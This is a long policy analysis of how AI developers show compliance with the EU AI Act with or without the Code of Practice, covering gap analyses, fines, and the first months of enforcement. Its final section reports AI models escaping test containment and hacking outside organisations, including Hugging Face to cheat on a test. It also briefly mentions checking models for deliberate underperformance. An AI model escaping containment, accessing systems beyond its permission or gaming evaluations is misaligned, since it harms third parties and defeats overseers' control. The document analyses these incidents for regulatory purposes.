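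For the evaluation, Tarnwick needs to identify the purpose of the Code's measure and show that its own arrangement serves it. Outside evaluators bring skills that a company may lack, and they have no stake in the launch. Tarnwick could use its testers' qualifications and methods to show that they have the necessary skills. It might show that they had 25 business days (the Code suggests 20), tested the version with the fewest safeguards, and checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

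The second point is harder. Tarnwick could show that the team reports to a board committee, that nobody's bonus depends on the release date, and that the university obtained similar results in the tests it repeated. Tarnwick should also admit that the university saw only a sample.

Tarnwick has a good legal argument, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. The AI Office could reply that the state of the art now includes outside testing. The Commission has promised to consider that the market for outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent. That promise would do more for a company that looked for suitable evaluators and found none than for Tarnwick, which preferred its own team.

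The unmet measure is probably a gap against the Act as well as the Code. Not every gap against the Code is also a gap against the Act, because a few of the Code's measures go further. But harmful manipulation of large numbers of people fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, and a company that has never considered that risk has not assessed it.

Tarnwick might respond that its model only writes software and is poor at persuading people. If it can support that with evidence about the model's abilities and users, it has made an assessment and can move the measure to the "met differently" row. If it can't, a plan with dates does not make up for the missing assessment, because the duty applies from the day of release. The plan might make the AI Office more patient, but Tarnwick would do better to finish the assessment before the launch.

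The company's lawyers may dislike a candid gap analysis because it gives the regulator a written list of weak points. They could reasonably ask the company to mark each entry as either a departure from the Code or a failure to meet the Act. Leaving the weak points out would be worse, because the Commission can demand the underlying documents, and the company would then find the omissions harder to explain than the gaps.

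No one department can write the whole report. The general counsel's office might assemble it, but only the security, evaluation and product teams know what the company does in practice. A senior executive should approve the report, because the AI Office will treat it as the company's own account of what it does.

### The same exercise for copyright

A company that has signed only the safety chapter can use its Framework and Model Reports to cover Tarnwick's three rows, but it has to show separately that its documentation and copyright policy comply. xAI is the only company in this position, though this example is also invented.

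The company starts with a written copyright policy, which the Act requires of every provider. If its crawler obeys robots.txt, as the Code specifies, the head of data engineering could prove this with the crawler's settings and with logs from a sample of websites that had opted out. A description of the policy alone would not show whether the crawler follows it.

The Code uses official European lists to avoid pirate sites. The company instead keeps its own blocklist, based on court judgments and notices from publishers. Its copyright lawyer would file the criteria for adding a site and a check that the blocklist includes the sites on the official lists.

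Finally, the company has no contact point for complaints from rights holders. It could argue, perhaps correctly, that Article 53(1)(c) does not mention complaints. But making that argument would take more effort than setting up a contact address and a procedure for answering messages, which the legal department could do in a few days.

The AI Office can compare all this with the company's public training summary. If the policy describes careful handling of opt-outs but the summary doesn't name an opt-out protocol, the AI Office will probably ask about the difference.

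The Commission does not require a company to retrain a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025, or to make it "unlearn" data, if past actions can't be undone or the effort would be disproportionate. The company must disclose and justify such cases in both its copyright policy and its training summary.

### What counts as adequate?

The Act does not define "adequate". If a harmonised standard existed, companies could measure their practices against it, and any dispute would mostly be about technical details. Without one, a company's means could plausibly be read as adequate if they satisfy the Act, or only if they achieve at least as much as the Code.

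The Act's text suggests that a company outside the Code must show that it meets the Act's obligations, not that its measures are equivalent to the Code's. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) concern compliance with those obligations, and the Code is one way of showing it. By contrast, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical rules that fill in for missing standards, and a company that departs from them must show that its solution is at least equivalent. The Act sets no such requirement for companies that depart from a code of practice.

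The Act's requirements can become stricter over time. Article 55 calls for evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and Article 53 calls for state-of-the-art technologies to identify copyright opt-outs. The AI Office will partly judge the state of the art by what leading developers do, and most of them have signed the Code. If they all adopt a better test for dangerous capabilities, a company that still uses the old one may fall below the Act's standard.

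A company can't be sure in advance that the Commission will accept its methods. The Commission published a formal assessment of the Code's adequacy, but Article 53(4) does not require it to issue a similar decision on a company's own methods, or to reply by a certain date. A company that files its report and hears nothing back can't assume that the AI Office is satisfied. If the company and the Commission disagreed and the Commission took formal action, the Court of Justice of the EU could eventually have to decide what "adequate" means.

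There is no official form for showing compliance by alternative means, and the training summary shows how much room for dispute remains even when there is one. Blankvoort and colleagues found no guidance from the AI Office on how to judge whether a completed summary was transparent and useful enough. They devised their own test with 242 checks, 46 of them on scraped data alone, and a company could fill in every box on the form and still do badly on such a test.

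### Does the Code become the yardstick anyway?

Critics can fairly object that the Code is less voluntary than it looks. The Commission's only concrete suggestion to companies that refused to sign is to compare their practices with the Code, measure by measure. The form for reporting serious incidents follows the Code's list of what to report, although the duty to report comes from the Act. AI Office staff will also spend much of their time reading signatories' documents organised around the Code, and may come to see anything else as a deviation.

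A non-signatory that does a full gap analysis has completed much of the paperwork that signing would have required, but it does not get the increased trust that the Commission promises signatories.

The reply that the law leaves the means of compliance open is sound as a matter of law. When the Commission found the Code adequate, it established that following the Code is enough, but left open whether a company could do less and still comply. To find an infringement, the Commission would have to show a breach of Article 53 or 55, and leaving out one of the Code's measures does not prove one. The gap analysis is also optional, so a company can explain how it complies without comparing its measures to the Code's.

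The objection has more force in practice. Even if a company is free to choose its own method, it has to do the extra work of persuading an official who knows the Code's method well and may be seeing the company's for the first time. This is a reason to use the gap analysis selectively. Following the Code's structure saves everyone time on measures that restate the Act, such as assessing the main systemic risks. For measures that go beyond the Act, such as outside evaluation by default, a company should start from the Act's wording and explain why its own practice satisfies it.

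How much the Code constrains companies that refused it will depend on how the AI Office treats cases like Tarnwick's evaluation team. Accepting a well-argued case for internal testing would show that companies can comply by other means. But if the Office rejects every such case because external evaluators are required under the Code, the Code will in effect be compulsory, even though it is voluntary under the Act.

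### Could a framework written for another law serve?

Large developers would like to reuse safety documents they already write for other purposes, most obviously the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Nothing in the AI Act prevents a non-signatory from submitting that framework as evidence of compliance.

A framework limited to the Californian definition would cover only some of the EU's systemic risks. The Californian law covers catastrophes caused by a single incident, while the EU's systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights and to society that may build up without one. Such a framework could therefore address biological weapons thoroughly and omit manipulation altogether.

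California's deadlines are also different. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A company that applied that deadline to an attack on a power grid in Europe might struggle to show that it had reported "without undue delay". The framework also does not cover copyright or the information that a European firm needs when it builds on the model.

The Commission does not appear to have said publicly how much weight it would give a document written for California. The most useful approach would be to file the framework with a short supplement, similar to a gap analysis, that identifies what the EU rules add.

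International standards have a slightly clearer status. The Commission says the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented "relevant technical standards", including for cybersecurity, accountability and governance. It mentions harmonised standards in particular but does not exclude others, so ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, could also be considered.

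Certificates for these standards would be good evidence that a company has a working system of responsibilities, records and audits, but weaker evidence about a particular model. An auditor can confirm that Tarnwick has a procedure for testing its models without knowing whether the tests would detect a model that can help design a virus. Neither certificate would give Tarnwick a presumption of conformity. They would support the security and governance entries in its report, but Tarnwick would still have to do most of the work on evaluation and risk.

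### General validity and the Omnibus

Until July 2026, the Commission could have given the Code "general validity" through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the supervision of the member states. Doing so might have removed the option of showing compliance by other means.

One of the two law professors who drafted the copyright chapter argued that giving a code general validity would remove the other ways to demonstrate compliance. In the professor's reading, the Act gave such a code no legal effect except as a means of demonstrating compliance, and signatories could already use an adequate code for that. The professor concluded that general validity would only add something if it required every company, including those that had refused the code, to demonstrate compliance by reference to it. Because this consequence was so severe, the professor thought the Commission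 should grant general validity only after a code had proved its worth and no adequate alternative had emerged.

Article 53(4) poses a serious difficulty for this reading, because it offered alternative means to any provider that did not adhere to an approved code and made no exception for codes with general validity. An implementing act ranks below the Act and is supposed to carry out its rules, so the Commission probably could not have used one to remove an option that the Act expressly granted. A more modest interpretation is that general validity would have made the code's status uniform across the EU without affecting companies outside the code. No court had to choose between the two readings, because the Commission never used the power.

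The Digital Omnibus removed the power. The European Union published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, less than a week before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

The legislators explained in Recital 41 that the Commission should set uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that codes of practice did not meet that test because their legal effect is limited. The change was part of a wider effort to make the Act easier to apply. The Omnibus also removed a similar power over codes on labelling AI-generated content, and another over plans for monitoring high-risk systems after release.

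The text still allows a company outside the Code to show compliance by other means, despite two drafting errors. Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 cites Article 54(2), which concerns the EU representatives of foreign companies, but should almost certainly cite Article 55(2).

Section 5.1 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines still describes the old power, so a company reading only the guidelines would overestimate the risk. If the Commission now wanted to set a stricter benchmark for everyone while the Code remained adequate, its main option would be common specifications. Before adopting them, it would have to request a harmonised standard and find that the standards bodies had failed to deliver a satisfactory one in time. Even then, a company could use a different but equivalent method.

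## How does each choice change exposure to investigation and fines on paper?

The Commission has the same powers over every provider of a general-purpose model, and can impose the same maximum fine, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. Signing can change how often the Commission uses its powers, what it checks first and how large a fine it sets below the maximum. Most of this difference comes from enforcement policy, which the Commission could revise without changing the Act.

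### From questions to a recall

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The AI Office may use its formal powers if those talks are not sufficient.

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

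The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation either to check compliance when the company's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

Refusing to sign the Code does not give the AI Office grounds for an evaluation. If Meta answered an information request fully enough for the AI Office to judge its compliance, the Office would have no grounds for a compliance evaluation, though it could still investigate systemic risk.

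*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, lets the European Commission ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't see which tests they ran.

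Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then request corrective measures. It can tell a provider to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which covers EU representatives. It can require new safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

The Commission's power to demand compliance does not explicitly cover Article 55, on systemic risk. The Commission could therefore tell xAI to correct its copyright policy straight away, but would apparently have to evaluate Grok before requiring better safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. The Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55 without evaluating its model, which makes this gap less important.

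A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can act much faster in urgent cases. If it makes a preliminary finding of infringement and there is a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation lets it impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

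### How large a fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
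- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation

The same ceiling applies to all four, so a company that conceals a test result risks as large a fine as one that never ran the test. Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for companies that withhold information or access, although Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure probably comes from Article 99, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, which sets that limit for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

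Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million.

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200,966 million for 2025. The Bank of Finland's *Average annual exchange rates for the year 2025* lists the euro at $1.13, so Meta's revenue was about €177.8 billion and its maximum fine is about €5.3 billion. The other companies in the table are invented.

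| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million | 150% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €177.8 billion (Meta, 2025) | €5.3 billion | €5.3 billion | 3% |

The smallest companies could in theory face fines larger than their annual turnover under Article 101. Under Article 99, the lower of the two limits applies to small companies, so at the same 3% rate, a company with €10 million in turnover would face a maximum fine of €300,000. Article 101 has no equivalent rule. A small provider has to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate and on the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

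The figure for Meta holds only if the Commission counts the whole group's revenue. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the "provider", while Article 99 uses "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law usually covers a parent company and its subsidiaries. A company could therefore argue that only the revenue of the subsidiary responsible for the model counts. If accepted, this argument could greatly lower the maximum fines for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and OpenAI, which has an Irish subsidiary. It seems unlikely to succeed, because a group could then reduce its maximum fine by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue.

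Before fining a company, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, as when a company never publishes its training summary, the five years begin when it stops. A request for information or another investigative step restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

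### What the Commission promises signatories

The table compares the three positions. Its first three rows reflect enforcement policy, while the last two come from the Act.

| | Full signatory, such as OpenAI | Partial signatory, xAI | Non-signatory, such as Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of supervision | Whether the company follows the Code | The Code on safety; the company's own measures on documentation and copyright | Whether the company's own measures meet the Act |
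| Expected number of requests | Fewer | Probably fewer on safety and more on the other subjects | Possibly more, both for information and for access to models |
| Detail demanded | Mainly the documents the Code provides for, with further questions where necessary | The same on safety; a fuller explanation on the other subjects | More, including changes to a model throughout its life |
| Commitments when the Commission sets a fine | It must take Code commitments into account | It must do so, but only the safety commitments exist | No Code commitments to consider; the company can offer commitments under Article 93 |
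| Maximum fine | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |

According to the European Commission, the extra requests arise because the AI Office will know less about how a company outside the Code complies and will typically need more detail. This suggests that a non-signatory can reduce these requests by explaining clearly from the start how it complies, for instance with a gap analysis. The Commission has not said how it will divide its attention between the chapters a partial signatory has signed and those it has not, so xAI's column is partly inferred from the rule that a company loses the Code's benefits only for the chapters it leaves out.

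The promise is also loose. Non-signatories "may" receive more requests, and the Commission has set no limit on how many it can send to signatories. Christoph suggests that the AI Office could begin by asking every signatory to show how it is meeting its commitments, in which case signatories would receive requests before non-signatories.

Receiving fewer requests still helps a company, because each request takes up lawyers' and engineers' time and each answer creates a new risk of a fine if it contains an error. The AI Office also has reason to concentrate on companies it knows less about, because its staff is small. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

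The possible reduction in a fine is harder to estimate. Article 101 requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account but does not require a lower fine or set the size of any reduction. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat commitments implemented in line with a code as possible mitigating factors. A company that signed the Code but ignored its commitments would therefore have little to offer in mitigation.

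Signing may help more with fault. The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, and a company that carefully followed a code the Commission had found adequate could reasonably deny negligence. A non-signatory could make the same argument about its own method, but would have no official finding to support it.

### The risks of making specific promises

Signing gives the AI Office a more exact standard to check. Suppose attackers steal a model's weights and the company sends its first report nine days after finding out. A signatory has promised to report within five days, so the AI Office can establish that the report was late by comparing two dates. If the company had not signed, the Commission would have to show that nine days was an "undue delay" in the circumstances.

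Firms that build on a model can use the same standard when they complain to the AI Office about its provider, and the Commission can open proceedings as a result. If a signatory has left a firm waiting three weeks for an answer, the firm can cite the signatory's promise to reply within 14 days. A customer of Meta, which did not sign, would have to rely on the Act's more general duty to inform firms that build on its models.

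Breaking a commitment in the Code is still not an infringement in itself, and the rules on fines support that reading. Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine, and breaking a commitment is not one of them. It mentions the Code only as something for the Commission to consider when setting the amount. By contrast, under the new rules on AI systems that the Omnibus added, the punishable conduct listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments* includes failing to comply with a commitment that the AI Office has made binding, but the legislators wrote nothing similar about commitments in the Code.

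A missed commitment is therefore best understood as evidence, and its weight depends on what the Act requires. A signatory that ignores the risk of harmful manipulation has probably also breached Article 55, while one that relies on thorough internal testing may not have. The late report falls between these cases, because the company could argue that nine days was reasonable but would be contradicting a deadline it had accepted.

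A signatory that misses a commitment takes a greater risk by lying about it than by missing it. If it says in reply to a formal request that outside experts tested its model when they did not, it has supplied misleading information, and the Commission can fine it up to the full 3% even if internal testing would have satisfied the Act. It is less clear whether the same applies to a false statement in a Model Report that the company sent without a formal request, because this ground for a fine is tied to requests under Article 91. The Commission could remove the doubt by formally requesting the same report.

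### What withdrawal would do

A signatory would gain little by leaving the Code once an investigation had begun. Its duties under the Act would continue, and the Commission could still fine it for earlier infringements within the five-year period. The AI Office would keep the Frameworks and Model Reports it had already received, and the company would immediately have to show that it complied by other means.

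Withdrawal would free the company from the Code's deadlines and its rule on outside evaluators. This could make sense if the company had developed a good alternative and disagreed with a particular measure. But the company would lose the promised lighter supervision, and a sudden departure would probably prompt the questions it hoped to avoid. If the Commission later fined it, the company could still ask for credit for the time it had followed the Code.

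### Products built on a company's own model

The Code covers models, but most people use them through products such as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok, which the Act regulates separately as AI systems. National authorities supervise most AI systems. But under the European Commission's *Article 75*, as the Omnibus amended it, the AI Office has sole authority over a system if the same company or group developed both it and its underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. According to Digital Policy Alert, these rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

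Exceptions include AI connected with products covered by EU safety legislation, AI for critical infrastructure, and some systems used in policing, border control, finance and the courts.

Meta and xAI qualify on both grounds. Meta AI runs on Meta's own models and is built into Facebook and Instagram, while Grok runs on xAI's models and is built into X. Neither company could have avoided this supervision by signing more or less of the Code, and the same rule covers ChatGPT even though OpenAI signed the whole Code. But if an unrelated German firm built a recruitment tool on Meta's open-weight Muse Spark Open, the national authority would normally supervise it.

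A national authority that suspects a problem with Meta AI can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

The AI Office has powers to investigate these products that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it for models. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to preserve data and recover the cost of their work if they find a breach.

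The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also contains the duties on models. Documents from an inspection about Meta AI could therefore probably support a case about the model behind it. That would be a considerable drawback for a company that refused to sign the Code partly to keep its internal methods private.

Fines for systems follow Article 99, which does include the 1% tier. If Meta gave the AI Office misleading information about its assistant, the maximum fine would be about €1.8 billion, compared with €5.3 billion for misleading information about the model. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to force a company to cooperate or comply. On the most natural reading, the limit is 5% of the company's average daily turnover, which for Meta would be about €24 million a day.

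Article 99's highest fines, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, are for prohibited uses of AI. For Meta, 7% is about €12.4 billion. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans cover systems designed to produce such material. They also cover systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the bans apply from 2 December 2026.

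The sexualised images that people made with Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 predate these bans. But if Grok could still readily produce such images after 2 December, the AI Office could act against SpaceXAI under the AI Act, separately from the Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. The company's signature on the safety chapter would not be a defence in either case.

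## What have the first months of enforcement shown?

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In the first four months, the only one it publicly used against developers of general-purpose models was the mildest, the request for information. It sent requests to more than 30 companies in August without naming them. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. By 6 December it had announced no formal proceedings, but Bloomberg had reported that it was preparing to open them against both companies.

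OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, so a signature does not prevent an inquiry. It is much harder to tell whether signing makes an inquiry less likely, because the Commission chose companies for reasons that are only partly related to whether they had signed.

| Requests | Subject | Recipients | Reason for choosing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026, safety | Protecting models against theft, outside evaluation, monitoring after release | Some developers of the most advanced models, unnamed | The Commission left out some developers with which it already had a close dialogue |
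| August 2026, copyright | Compliance with the EU's copyright rules | More than 30 companies, unnamed | No published training-content summary, or no answer to informal questions |
| October 2026, incidents | Models that broke out of containment, any effects in the EU, and changes made since | OpenAI and Anthropic | The AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient |

### A year of informal talks

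From August 2025 companies had to meet the Act's duties, but the AI Office could not yet force them to answer questions, so it relied on informal technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission, the AI Office used these dialogues to improve how developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce systemic risks. They remain its first tool. Before the AI Office's powers began, the Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" and that the AI Office would, if anything, intensify the dialogues.

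Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls supervision during that year very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler has therefore seen how the AI Office treats providers in private, but also has an interest in staying on good terms with the regulator.

Informal talks help both sides because an engineer can describe an unfinished test or admit a weakness without a lawyer checking every sentence. But the AI Office has less power to ensure that what it hears is accurate, because the Act's fine for misleading information applies to responses to formal requests.

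Outsiders can't easily judge whether the talks worked. The Commission says most of the relevant providers "have signed and are implementing" the Code, but it gave no figures or examples to show how well they are implementing it.

### The first formal requests

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began and two weeks after the detailed rules on evaluations and proceedings took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview published two days later. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she described two groups of questions.

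The first group went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission asked how they protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen told the AI Office's panel of scientific advisers that the security questions also covered whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

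The Commission's question about outside evaluators matters most to companies that refused the Code. The Act does not require outside evaluation, so these companies can still explain why their own testers are enough. But any of them that received the question had to defend its arrangements on a point where the Code sets the default.

Mätzler likewise takes the requests to mean that the AI Office now expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". But the Act requires companies outside the Code to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the Code's chapters. The phrase is Mätzler's and may just be shorthand. If the AI Office also measures non-signatories against the chapters, though, the Code has already become the practical benchmark for companies that rejected it.

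The second group of questions concerned copyright. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the EU's rules. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Accounts differ on what the figure of 30 covers. Euractiv applies it only to the copyright questions, while an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, applies it to all the requests. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which suggests a common questionnaire with a longer version for the most advanced developers. If so, both accounts could be right.

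The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company cannot be fined for ignoring a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. To compel a reply, the Commission has to issue a binding decision. Euractiv describes a similar escalation for the AI Act letters, in which the Commission sends a second request and a company that still does not reply risks a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act does not mention a second request, so a company that ignored the first letter would be relying on the Commission to send another before fining it.

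AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, so receiving one is weak evidence that a company has done anything wrong.

### Did signing affect who received a request?

The Commission had promised signatories more trust and warned other companies that they might receive more requests. The August letters were the first chance to see whether it would act on this.

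Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider because it had already had "a very close dialogue" with some of them in the preceding months. On copyright, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions. When explaining which providers the Commission contacted, Virkkunen did not mention whether they had signed the code.

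Signing may still have helped indirectly. A company that sends the AI Office its risk reports and attends the Signatory Taskforce is probably already in close dialogue with the office. This fits what the Commission originally expected, which was that it would have to ask non-signatories for more information because it knew less about them. But Meta could have earned the same treatment by answering informal questions fully, and a signatory could have lost it by ceasing to answer.

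The Commission's list of signatories has 22 companies, including xAI. If more than 30 companies received requests, at least nine of them had signed no part of the Code. This doesn't show that the Commission singled out non-signatories, because many small developers have never signed, and some of them may also have failed to publish a summary.

The copyright questions may also have affected signatories more than Meta, which refused to sign. The Trinity College Dublin researchers' list of models without training summaries included models from several full signatories but none from Meta. If those summaries were still missing in August, those signatories would have met the Commission's criterion and Meta would not. However, the list may have been incomplete or out of date by then.

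xAI should have been fairly safe on the same criterion, because it had published its first summary on 8 July. It could still have received a letter if it had left informal questions unanswered.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Even with a full list of the companies contacted, it would be hard to compare signatories with non-signatories, because very few developers of the most advanced models are outside the Code. Whether Meta received a letter would be better evidence about Meta than about non-signatories in general.

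### Do signatories comply better?

The training-content summary is the easiest duty for outsiders to check, because every company has to publish it on the same template. Euractiv reports that many developers had provided little information by August 2026, and some had provided none.

Results were poor in both the January 2026 search for summaries and the Dublin researchers' grades, and signatories were not a visible exception. The Code does not cover the summary, but these results show that signing it does not indicate general diligence about the Act.

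Safety practice is closer to what the Code covers, but the available scores also give little support for treating signing as a mark of quality. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, for example, Mistral, which signed the Code, scored below Meta, which refused. The index grades companies on much more than the Code requires, so a low score does not establish that Mistral has broken a commitment.

A fair test would compare each signatory's Framework and Model Reports with the Code, measure by measure, and then examine non-signatories in the same way. Only the AI Office has the full documents. The test would also need to account for the safety policies that some signatories had before the Code existed, since those companies might have signed because they already did much of what signatories commit to.

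### Models that escaped from their tests

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an environment designed to contain them during a security test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test.

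The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Borak names Meta as a third company whose models were involved in hacking incidents that summer. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed passwords, treating the systems as part of the exercise.

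| Company | Position on the Code | What happened | Public evidence of a report to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full signatory | Two models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face | It notified the EU under the AI Act |
| Anthropic | Full signatory | Models gained access to three organisations | A Commission official reportedly confirmed that it had informed the Commission |
| Google | Full signatory | A model entered three companies' systems | Unclear |
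| Meta | Non-signatory | At least one hacking incident | Unclear |

These incidents involved loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four risks that the safety chapter requires companies to assess. The European Commission also names both among the large-scale harms that the Act's rules for the most advanced models address. Three of the four companies had committed to assessing these risks, and the fourth, Meta, had its own framework covering both. Neither approach prevented these incidents. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Soares that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

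The incidents were also the first serious test of incident reporting. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as telling reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. If the quotation is accurate, both companies reported the incidents when the Commission could not yet fine them for not reporting.

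A company can inform the Commission before the public and still miss the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Faisal (2026) writes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July. If Anthropic already knew about a breach on 23 July, its report to the AI Office was due by 28 July. The dates on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports arrived do not appear to be public.

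OpenAI's case also shows why the Code requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks. Faisal reports that on 1 October, more than two months after the hack became public, OpenAI said it had notified over 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. A single report in July could not have covered the full extent of the incident, which was still emerging in the autumn.

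Meta, which did not sign the Code, has no fixed reporting deadline. Comparing how quickly Meta and OpenAI reported would give the best available evidence on whether the Code's deadlines change behaviour. Outsiders can't make that comparison, but the AI Office could if Meta sent it a report.

### From questions towards a formal case

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

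The enforcement that followed was much milder. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission had promised to proceed in this order.

The Commission later confirmed both names. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the AI Office asked the companies about every time their models had breached containment. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions after a special meeting on 9 October.

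The request for "all instances" has changed the companies' legal position since the summer. A company that left a minor escape out of its voluntary documents had probably not broken any rule on misleading information. If it leaves the same escape out of its reply to a formal request, the Commission can fine the company solely for giving an incomplete reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company immediately commented. Opening proceedings would not mean that the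 Commission had found an infringement, and it could still close the cases without a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, were the first named targets, while Meta, which had its own incident, was not named. One explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July, before the other two companies became part of the story. The seriousness of the OpenAI hack may also have contributed. Google signed the Code too and has not been named, so it is unlikely that the Commission is simply holding signatories to a stricter standard. The Commission may also have questioned Meta without saying so publicly.

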